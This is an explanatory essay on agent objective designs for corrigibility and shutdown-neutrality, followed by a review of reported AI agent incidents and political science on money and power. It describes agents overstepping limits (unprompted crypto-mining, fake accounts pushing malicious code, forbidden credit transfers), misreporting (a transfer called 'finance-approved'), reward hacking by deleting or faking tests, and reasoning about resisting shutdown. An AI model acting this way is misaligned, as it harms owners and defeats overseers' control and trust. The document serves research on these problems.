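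This design has a practical advantage over the more common approach of maximizing one objective subject to a limit on another. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about discounting, a lexicographic agent has a best policy that works from every starting point and involves no random choices. For an agent with a limit on risk, the best policy may depend on where it starts and may require random choices.

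But under strict priority, the top objective can absorb every resource. The toy shop's safety score is 10√y, which keeps rising with the amount y spent on checks, so the agent spends all 100 units on checks. The last unit adds only about 0.5 to the safety score, while the first unit spent on sales would have added 10 to the sales score. If the budget doubled, the second 100 units would go to checks too. The agent would keep selling toys only if this brought in more money for checks. Strict priority therefore stops the agent from giving up safety for sales, but still requires it to give up sales whenever that would improve safety.

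Ties are also rare when outcomes are uncertain. If one catalog layout has a one-in-a-billion higher chance of misleading a parent about a toy, the agent rejects that layout no matter how much it would increase sales. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where trade-offs are out of the question, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### Thresholds and slack

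A designer can limit how far an agent pursues its top objective by setting a level that counts as enough. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes agents with a threshold for every objective except the last. The agent treats all values above a threshold as equal. If the threshold for safety is 83.7, which is the score from 70 units of checks, the agent spends 70 on checks and 30 on sales. A floor of 70 on checks produces the same split, but the agent with the threshold would not spend less on checks even if it were allowed to.

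Above the threshold, though, the agent places no value on additional safety. It would give up the 71st unit of checks for a single extra sale, but with only 69 units it would close the shop if that were the only way to get one more. The agent therefore still spends a donor's gift for safety on sales, as it did under the floor.

Because the threshold applies to the expected score, the agent can also trade safety in one possible future for safety in another. A plan with equal chances of scoring 100 and 68 has an expected score of 84, so it passes, even though half the time it scores well below the threshold. If this plan needs less than 70 units, the agent will adopt it and put the units it saves toward sales.

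The designer can instead specify *slack*, how far an objective may fall below its best achievable value. Tercan and Prabhu compare "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" with a fixed limit of 30 minutes. If the toy shop's owner allows 5 percent slack in safety, the agent has to score 95 out of a possible 100. That takes 90.25 units and leaves 9.75 for sales, which give a sales score of about 31. Under strict priority, the agent gave up those 31 points for the last 5 points of safety.

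Thresholds also make learning harder. The usual method adapts Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action partly from the value of the best next action. With thresholds, the best next action can depend on how much of an objective the agent has already achieved, which the method doesn't track. Tercan and Prabhu found that it fails on a common type of task, in which the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower ones concern the route. They propose adjusting the agent's policy directly to improve the most important unmet objective while preserving the ones ranked above it.

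### Strict gaps between weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets the effect of a strict ranking from an ordinary weighted sum. He wants agents to be *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown. At each step, the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It has five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

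1. Deference: the agent gets +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points if it changes the chance that the off switch will work.
3. Truthfulness: it gets +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: it loses points if it changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals.
5. Task reward: it gets the ordinary reward for its job, which can't go above B or below −B.

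The task reward must be limited, because a large enough reward could otherwise outweigh the penalty for an irreversible action or a lie. Suppose the limit B is 1 and every irreversible action lowers the caution score by at least 0.1. Weights of 63, 42, 41, 40 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An irreversible action lowers the weighted total by at least 4 points, and the agent can gain at most 2 from its task. A lie lowers the total by 82 points, and the agent can gain at most 42 from the lower-weighted scores.

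The minimum of 0.1 is just as important, because a weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking only when violations have a minimum size. If an action lowered the caution score by only 0.01, the agent would lose 0.4 points after weighting, and a modest task reward could outweigh that loss.

Developers would have to train models to estimate these scores, and the estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in a single step is at most a constant times a measure of the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 1.03, so a total error of 0.01 means the probability of a violation is at most about 1 percent per step.

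His result for many steps is much more restrictive. It depends on the discount factor γ, the fraction of a reward's current value that the agent gives it if it comes one step later. One condition requires the safety margin for caution to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total score. But the margin can't exceed the fourth weight, and the four safety weights add up to more than 4.5 times the fourth, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1. Developers who want an agent to plan ahead normally choose a factor close to 1.

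Nayebi's design prevents the agent from gaining task reward through disobedience, lies or irreversible actions, but not from moving money between the jobs that make up its task. If the bookshop agent needs approval to spend the charity's money on advertisements, it can truthfully tell the owner that last month's advertisements made a profit and leave out what happened to the leaflets. The truthfulness score penalizes false statements but not selective ones. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can wait for approval every time and still do harm if people approve the wrong things.

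### Making large losses expensive

A designer who doesn't want a strict ranking can still make large losses very hard to offset. One way is to give each objective a *concave* score, in which each further gain counts for less and each further loss counts for more. For example, an agent could count a gain of x as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as eˣ − 1, then add up the results. The gain it would need on one objective to make up for a loss on another rises very quickly:

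| Loss on one objective | Gain needed on another |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | about 194 million |

An agent with this score won't ruin one objective to help another, but it will exchange small losses for small gains at close to one for one. The trades it accepts also depend heavily on where the designer puts zero. If the agent has a surplus of 10 on safety, giving up half of it lowers the score by only about 0.6 points, because safety is still above zero.

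In 2023, researchers compared this concave agent with a thresholded one in a small simulated task called BreakableBottles. The agent had to carry bottles along a row of five squares and deliver two of them. It could carry two at once, but then had a 10 percent chance of dropping and breaking one on each square along the way. The agent earned 25 points per delivery, lost a point per step, and received a separate penalty for bottles on the ground. The researchers judged it by a hidden score that subtracted 50 points for each bottle left on the ground at the end.

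They trained each agent for 5,000 rounds, tested it for another 100, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They also included an agent that simply added its two rewards together. These were the average hidden scores:

| Agent | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | 6.5 | 36.0 |
| Thresholded | 1.8 | 36.0 |
| Simple sum | 1.5 | 27.4 |

The concave agent learned faster, but the thresholded agent caught up. Early in training, the thresholded agent sometimes picked up two bottles and then stopped doing anything useful, because it couldn't put one down and any move risked a breakage that its threshold didn't allow. The concave agent always gave some weight to deliveries.

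The concave agent did much worse in another task, which required moving a box out of the way. After training, the thresholded agent pushed the box aside and scored 40, while the concave agent usually took a shorter route that jammed the box in a corner, and averaged 4.4. The concave agent was also sensitive to the size of the penalties. Dividing the penalty in BreakableBottles by 100 lowered its score after training from 36 to 7, and lowered the thresholded agent's score to 17.

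A third experiment tested conversion more directly. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and water, and could also collect gold. The researchers compared the concave agent with one whose score for gains had a ceiling. When they made gold 16 times more valuable, the concave agent collected about 413 more units of it over 5,000 steps and ended up with slightly less food and water. The researchers considered this desirable because they wanted the agent to respond to a big opportunity. But it also means a concave score doesn't prevent conversion if the gain is large and the loss is small.

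### Refusing to compare

All of these agents can rank any two plans, but an agent with preferential gaps can't rank some pairs. Thornley proposes using such gaps to make agents accept shutdown. An agent should have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length, where a life ends at shutdown. It should have no preference between a short life and a long one and choose at random, even if one of them is made better or worse by any amount.

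Thornley also assumes that a competent agent with no preference between lives of different lengths won't give up anything to make one length more likely, and calls such an agent *neutral*. Similarly, if you like five ice cream flavors and have no preference between any two of them, you won't pay the seller to rig a wheel that picks one at random.

In his main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life much more likely:

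| Choice | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because the expected number of paperclips is 1.8 if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each lifespan. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether its life is short or long.

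Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths need not resist half the time, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will last. Both choices in the table leave some chance of either length, so the agent isn't choosing between lengths and can prefer one choice to the other.

This stops the agent from trading resources for survival, which matters because money, compute and influence would all help it avoid shutdown. The agent can still gather all three for other purposes. Thornley's proof also assumes that resisting shutdown leaves the agent with less of what it values. Suppose the paperclip maker could make one extra paperclip by copying itself to a second server, no matter how long it ran before shutdown. It would make the copy, even if that also made it much harder to shut down.

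The agent's designers also have to create the gaps. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built as optimizers can't represent gaps. An agent that adds up weighted objectives always finds one of two options better or both equal. Other methods list the options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another, but they can't tell a gap from a tie. Thornley avoids this problem by defining a gap in terms of the agent's behavior. During training, the agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose a length at random. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that the gaps needn't leave the agent open to money pumps.

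This training has worked in simple environments. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* expresses the hope that such agents won't spend resources on resisting shutdown, and Thornley reports that the method worked well on simple learning agents in 2025. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues applied it to agents with neural networks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their experiments, in which an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button that makes the game longer. They measured how evenly the agent chose between game lengths, and what share of the most coins possible it collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

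Thorstad objects that the second measure, usefulness, misses a large loss. Suppose a short game has one coin and a long game has ten. An agent that always presses the button to get the long game collects ten coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because each collects every coin available in the time it has. If the long game had a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time.

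He compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they'd rather have kept the money whether or not they go to jail. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay $10 to protect their car from a smashed windshield. He says their mistake is to ignore their preference for paying and keeping the windshield over not paying and losing it. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one.

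That rebuts the charge of irrationality, but the agent's owner still bears the cost of the lost coins. She can avoid some of this cost by deciding herself how long the agent runs and paying for its maintenance, since the agent won't pay for repairs that only keep it running.

Thorstad also doubts that agents need this design. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep working and still stop on request, partly because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. If training reliably produced such agents, this would take less work than making them neutral. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training doesn't reliably produce them.

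### Removing the reason to use a route

In 2022, the AI researchers Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives*, which keep the agent's goal but remove its reason to pursue that goal in a particular way. The designers draw a diagram of what affects what and mark a variable that the agent shouldn't use as a means. They reward the agent only for effects of its actions that don't pass through this variable.

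Suppose the bookshop agent can either recommend books that suit its customers, for a profit of $100, or push a thriller series. The series would bring in $90 at the customers' current tastes, and getting them hooked would bring in another $60. An ordinary profit maximizer pushes the series. If the designers mark tastes as off limits, they calculate the profit from each option as if tastes had not changed. The series is then worth only $90, so the agent recommends the books that suit its customers.

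The same method could protect the charity's $500. The designers could calculate the agent's profit score as if all of that money had gone to leaflets, so that spending it on advertisements would add nothing to the score. But the diagram has to include every path by which the money could affect the bookshop's profit. The agent might overpay a printer for leaflets, and the printer might give the bookshop cheap catalogs in return. If the diagram has no arrow from the printer to the bookshop's costs, the profit from the catalogs still counts toward the score.

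Removing the incentive to change something doesn't give the agent a reason to protect it, so the agent could still change its customers' tastes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for things that are unlikely to change much unless someone tries to change them.

*Attainable utility preservation* doesn't require the designers to list routes. Turner proposed it in 2020 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, and Nayebi's caution score is a version of it. The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. If R is the ordinary reward for an action a in state s, the agent maximizes

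R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ measures how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

This penalizes a resource for being fungible. Suppose there are ten auxiliary goals and $100 would help with all of them, raising each Qᵢ by 0.1. The agent's penalty for taking the money is 0.1λ. The penalty for accepting a favor from the nurse that raises only one Qᵢ by 0.1 is 0.01λ. The agent therefore has a reason to get what it needs for its current task and not to build up general-purpose wealth.

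But a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty. If λ is 20, taking the $100 lowers the agent's score by 2 points, so the agent will take it for any task reward above 2. Nayebi's weights would prevent this by limiting the task reward. In 2020, the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the agent could also get around the penalty by building a powerful helper while keeping its own abilities about the same. The helper could gather resources on the agent's behalf, because the penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve.

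### The nearest unblocked strategy

Armstrong's helper and the printer's cheap catalogs are examples of what Arbital calls the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When designers block an agent's best plan, it may choose a very similar plan that the block doesn't cover. This problem is probably the most serious objection to firewalls of any kind.

The substitute doesn't have to be as good as the original. Moving 10 units of the donor's gift to sales raised the toy shop agent's score from about 154.4 to 154.9. If the designers block transfers between the two accounts, the agent could overpay a safety inspector who also takes catalog photographs, and get the photographs at a discount. If this wastes 5 percent of the money, the agent still scores 154.6, so the block only reduces its gain. A more capable agent can consider more plans, so it is more likely to find one that wastes very little.

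Designers also have no general way to rule out such a plan in advance. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions. He also proves that designers can check efficiently for violations within a limited number of steps. That would help with a short task, but an agent that runs a business for years could build up goodwill during those steps and use it afterwards.

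Defenders of these designs reply that the objection applies mainly to blocks on particular methods, which Thornley tries to avoid in *The Shutdown Problem* and his later work. A neutral agent won't give up resources to change when it shuts down, whether by paying a bribe, using a week of computing time or calling in a favor. Blocking one way of resisting shutdown therefore gives the agent no reason to look for another.

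Thornley also argues that a simple condition like this should be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown. To acquire that aversion, an agent would have to learn what people count as resisting, which includes avoiding shutdown by manipulating its user but not by doing good work. A neutral agent only has to lack a preference about how long it runs. He presents neutrality as a third line of defense, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting. It therefore doesn't have to prevent every way of resisting, as long as those that remain don't require the agent to give anything up.

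## What AI agents have done with money, compute and influence

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of real shops, simulated budgets and whole computers. In each case, the model reads the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and then chooses its next action.

The recorded behavior falls into three groups. Sometimes an agent seeks a resource because its task rewards it, as when an agent told to make a profit sells snacks. Sometimes it takes resources that its task doesn't call for, or that the rules forbid, while still working on that task. And an agent could gain a resource under one objective and use it for another, as the bookshop agent does when its sales pay for leaflets. Researchers have seen many cases of the first kind, some of the second and hardly any of the third.

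### Money earned because the task rewards it

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the agent's instructions: it owned a vending machine, had to generate profits, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

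Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, with newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and more machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to pressure Claudius. This agent announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and forbade profit margins under 50 percent.

The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the revenue entirely. If the two agents had cared only about profit, they would have guarded their margins. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

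Claudius bought goods to resell, so its spending served the same objective as its earnings. It came closest to a different use of money when an employee reported thefts from the fridge and Claudius offered them $10 an hour to become its security officer. It backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, and a guard would only have protected the shop's profits anyway. Anthropic also gave Claudius no way to pay for things itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. The shop therefore provides little evidence of what an agent would do with money it could spend freely.

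The people around the shop converted one resource into another more than the agent did. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. This persuasion briefly gave Mihir authority over the business, and the project's overseers had to take control back.

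Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson built a simulated version of such a shop, Vending-Bench (2025), in which a single run can last for more than 20 million tokens (word fragments). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, according to the main result as quoted in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta. But every model had some runs that failed, for example after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Backlund and Petersson present the simulation partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which many dangerous scenarios would require. But the model has only one business to run, so the simulation can't show whether it would spend its profits on anything else.

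### Resources taken beyond the task

Deciding when an agent has taken more than it needs requires some judgment. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies simulated communities of language-model agents, classifies an attack on another agent as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to survive, and as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough. It also classifies pushing factories to merge in order to control wages as power-seeking.

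Some tests measure only what a model writes. InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios from 2025, covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. None of these categories is about money. The test uses a second model to score written answers, so it can't show whether an agent would actually acquire or spend anything.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used InstrumentalEval to check whether reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. They tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive stages of its training. After the model had learned from example answers, the judge flagged 25 percent of its responses. The share rose to 38 percent after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 46 percent early in reinforcement learning on problems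 with checkable answers. It then fell to 12 percent in the final version. A larger model from the same family started at 36 percent and finished at 22.

This counts against the idea that rewarding success makes a model steadily more power-seeking. But a single scenario shifts the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and where the rate peaked, two judging models agreed on only 55 percent of the responses. Alparslan and colleagues also cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, so a version that had learned to reason longer might have reached the limit before writing anything for the judge to flag.

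*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how agents act by giving seven models control of a Linux computer and asking them to do maintenance tasks in runs of ten, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A judging model flagged 51 tasks in which an agent took more resources, permissions or control than the task required. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. The average score for acquiring resources alone was 0.87 percent.

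When the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it could recognize obvious cases. The low rate therefore probably means that the models seldom sought more than they needed. But each task lasted at most 25 turns, which gave an agent little time to benefit from anything extra. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last for days or weeks.

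Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, set an agent's goal against a stated limit. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because a team has run short of credits, and the agent can take credits from another team without the approval that the finance department requires. In another, it can submit a computing job under an account with a higher quota that nobody assigned to it. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. How often they did so depended on the circumstances:

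| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents took shortcuts much more often when they had no other way to succeed, but telling them that the stakes were critical made no difference. An audit of the 86 shortcut runs confirmed that the agent was using the shortcut to finish its task in 83 of them, and in 74 of those 83 it had tried the official route first. This resembles the toy shop's spending floor, where a stricter rule gave the agent more to gain by getting around it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

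The best-known case outside of tests of an agent taking a resource without being told to happened during the training of ROME, a model for software work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own account, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training and opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

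Mining turns compute into money, which looks like conversion, but *Let It Flow* reports no purchase with the proceeds and no sign that the mining improved the agent's score. The developers call such events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The phrase is odd because an instrumental act serves a further goal, and a side effect need not. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* treats the mining as a side effect rather than a deliberate choice. The agent may have just reproduced commands from its training data. Unless evidence emerges that the agent had a use for the coins, the case shows only that it took compute beyond its task.

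One incident involving influence occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organizations. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software maintainer and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. No real-world harm followed.

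The model used the fake accounts as a social means to a technical end, which is a kind of conversion. It shows that an agent may turn to people to get access to machines. But the model pursued one objective throughout and didn't use the accounts for anything else. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had also allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the conditions were unusually permissive.

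### Resources carried from one objective to another

The task with the cloud credits comes closest to a transfer between objectives. In one run with the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 scaled back its services and was still 500 credits short. It took 500 credits from an analytics team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the accounts later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

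GLM-5.1 spent money reserved for one purpose on another, which an objective firewall is supposed to prevent. But it was responsible only for its own team. It hadn't earned the credits, and nobody scored it on analytics, so it never had to weigh one of its objectives against another. It behaved more like the agent in the Bit Universe, which burns the bits of a region it doesn't value, than like the bookshop agent, which would be responsible for both jobs.

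Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tested simple barriers in the same experiment, repeating the blocked version of three tasks with the two Gemini models. Without these barriers, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three measures reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder of the policy, a statement of the boundary in the prompt, and an approved way for the agent to report that it was stuck. Most of the remaining cases were credit transfers, where the agent had a tool that could move the money and solve the problem at once. Owners can't rely on the agent's own report to catch such transfers. In another run, Gemini Flash described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved".

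A smaller example comes from the maintenance tasks in *SysAdmin*. In half of the runs, the agent was told it would be terminated if its tests had a pass rate below 70 percent at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 always finished its current task first, but it often then went back to repair earlier tasks it had failed, especially under this threat. At one point it noted that its pass rate was 69 percent. It used spare turns from one task on another because both counted toward the same target, much as Robert moves money between wards. But the resource was only a few minutes of work, and the computer's owner would presumably have welcomed the repairs.

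*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) came closer to the conditions that the case for conversion assumes. It tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on a task with two objectives. At each of 100 steps, a model could harvest up to ten units in total, divided between the objectives in any proportion. Both objectives had diminishing returns, so the best policy was to keep them roughly level.

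The models often failed to balance the two objectives. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units sensibly for a few steps, then began to favor the first objective. From the eleventh step it put all ten units there, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An optimizer would have favored the second objective, where another unit was worth far more. A hint about the need for balance helped, but even with it GPT-4o mini finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

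In a related task, the models had to keep two independent quantities near their targets. GPT-4o mini did well at first in one run, but later consumed increasing amounts of one quantity until that quantity was nearly 11,000 units above its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to copy its own recent actions. They also hypothesize that developers train models on scores that add objectives together without diminishing returns, so that concentrating on one objective often looks good enough.

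These failures show that language models don't automatically equalize the value of the last unit across their objectives. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose used small models from 2024 and ran each task only ten times per model. A more capable model that balanced its objectives would also be more like the optimizer assumed in the case for conversion, and would have more reason to move a gain to wherever it was most valuable.

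None of these studies and incidents clearly shows an agent earning a resource under one objective and then spending it on a separate one without being told to. This is weak evidence that agents won't do so, because most of the agents, including Claudius and those with too few credits, had only one objective.

### Role-play, prompting and cheating

Even the cases of agents taking too much may not show a drive to gather resources, since a model might have misbehaved because it believed the situation was fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues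 recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for anyone deciding what access to give an agent, because an agent that wrongly believes its situation is fictional can do as much damage as one that knows it is real.

Role-play is a less likely explanation for the shortcuts in the office tasks. A search of the 1,680 transcripts found 11 with clear signs that the agent suspected a test, and the agent took the shortcut in only one of those. However, agents could have had suspicions they didn't express.

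The wording of instructions explains more. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown, and a follow-up that traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. In their own tasks, vague rules raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate of power-seeking in *SysAdmin* at 5.6 percent, could see a list of upcoming tasks and treated it as permission to start them. It sometimes guessed what a task involved from its name alone. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucination, and an agent that invents assignments isn't necessarily pursuing a goal.

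*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended work. After 15 turns of trying to configure a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested it. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the tests and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. Both models were under pressure to pass tests, and both found a way to do so without extra money, computing power or influence. Spending limits wouldn't have stopped either of them. An agent that can fake its score has less reason to gather resources than one that has to earn it, so an agent that breaks rules to meet a target won't necessarily hoard money as well.

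AI agents may sometimes fail without pursuing any consistent goal. Anthropic has raised the possibility that AI systems will go wrong mainly through incoherence, meaning unpredictable, self-undermining behavior. Claudius and its chief executive sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night, which did not seem to serve the goal of selling snacks.

Incoherence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agents responded to whether a shortcut would help. They took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was allowed and useful, and in one when it was allowed but useless. This supports the first step in the case for conversion, that agents take resources because they are useful. It doesn't show whether an agent would then convert what it gained into another resource.

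A direct test would resemble the bookshop. Researchers would give one agent two jobs with separate scores and budgets, and a tool for moving money between the budgets. They would forbid transfers in some runs and not mention them in others. They would also vary whether extra money could improve the second job. If the agent moved money only when it helped, without any suggestion in its instructions, that would be good evidence of conversion by default. The runs that forbid transfers would matter more to the owner, because an honest bookkeeper might also move money between two accounts if nobody had told them not to.

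## Whether AI makes wealth easier to turn into political power

AI agents in tests have hardly ever used resources gained for one objective to pursue another, but people do it all the time. Of these uses, democracies have worried most about people turning wealth into political power, and many of their laws exist to stop it.

### Blocked exchanges

In *Spheres of Justice*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1983) called such laws *blocked exchanges*. Citizens may not sell their votes, officials may not sell their decisions, and judges may not sell their verdicts. Walzer's list for the United States also includes prizes and exemption from military service. In 1863, the government did sell that exemption, for $300, to men drafted to fight in the Civil War.

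Walzer objected to *dominance*, where people who have one good can use it to get most other goods. He didn't mind some people having more money than others. One of his examples of dominance is George Pullman, a maker of railway cars who built a town near Chicago for his workers in the 1880s. Pullman's company owned the houses and shops, and he governed the residents much as he ran his factory. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the property it didn't need for manufacturing. Walzer agreed that owning a town shouldn't bring the right to govern the people in it.

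These rules mostly cover direct exchanges. Paying someone $100 for a vote is a crime, but spending $100 on advertisements that change the same vote is legal.

Wealth may also fail to dominate politics because politics requires many resources and different people hold them. *Who Governs?*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl (1961), examines how New Haven, Connecticut, made decisions about party nominations, public schools and urban redevelopment. Dahl found that mostly different people were in charge of each. Money, popularity, jobs and social standing all brought some influence, but people with a lot of one often had little of another, a pattern he called *dispersed inequalities*. It resembles the narrow legal authority that Baldwin regarded as a safeguard.

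Dahl didn't think this ruled out conversion. Most citizens leave most of their political resources unused, so a skilled politician who uses everything available can turn a little influence into a lot. Dahl called this "pyramiding". New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, won popularity through redevelopment and used that popularity to get support for more.

Critics thought Dahl had underestimated the influence of wealth. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that a study of decisions misses the issues that powerful people keep off the agenda. In 1978 the sociologist William Domhoff went back to New Haven's records and concluded that business leaders had shaped redevelopment before Lee took it up.

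### What money buys in politics

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) asked *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending almost $2 trillion a year. If contributions could buy policy, companies should have given far more. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the effect donors wanted. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

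But a legislator can help a donor without changing a recorded vote. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose whether each request described the people attending as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to meet people described as donors. This is strong evidence that money buys access, but the experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed anything.

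In *Quid Pro Quo?*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) tested whether companies gain financially from donating to candidates. They compared companies whose preferred candidates narrowly won with those whose candidates narrowly lost. If politicians repaid their donors, the first group's share prices should have risen relative to the second's, but Fowler and colleagues found no such benefit.

Voters' minds are also hard to change with money. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Campaigns had more success in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

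*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known evidence for the other side. It covers 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that one in five affluent Americans supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, Gilens and Page found that the views of people with average incomes made almost no difference.

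*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) uses the same data and reaches a much milder conclusion. The middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. They disagreed on 185, and the rich got their way on 53 percent of those. "Rich" here also means people at the 90th percentile of income, who are comfortable but can't finance a national campaign. The data are therefore weak evidence about billionaires, and they can't be used to tell whether affluent people win by spending money or because officials come from similar backgrounds.

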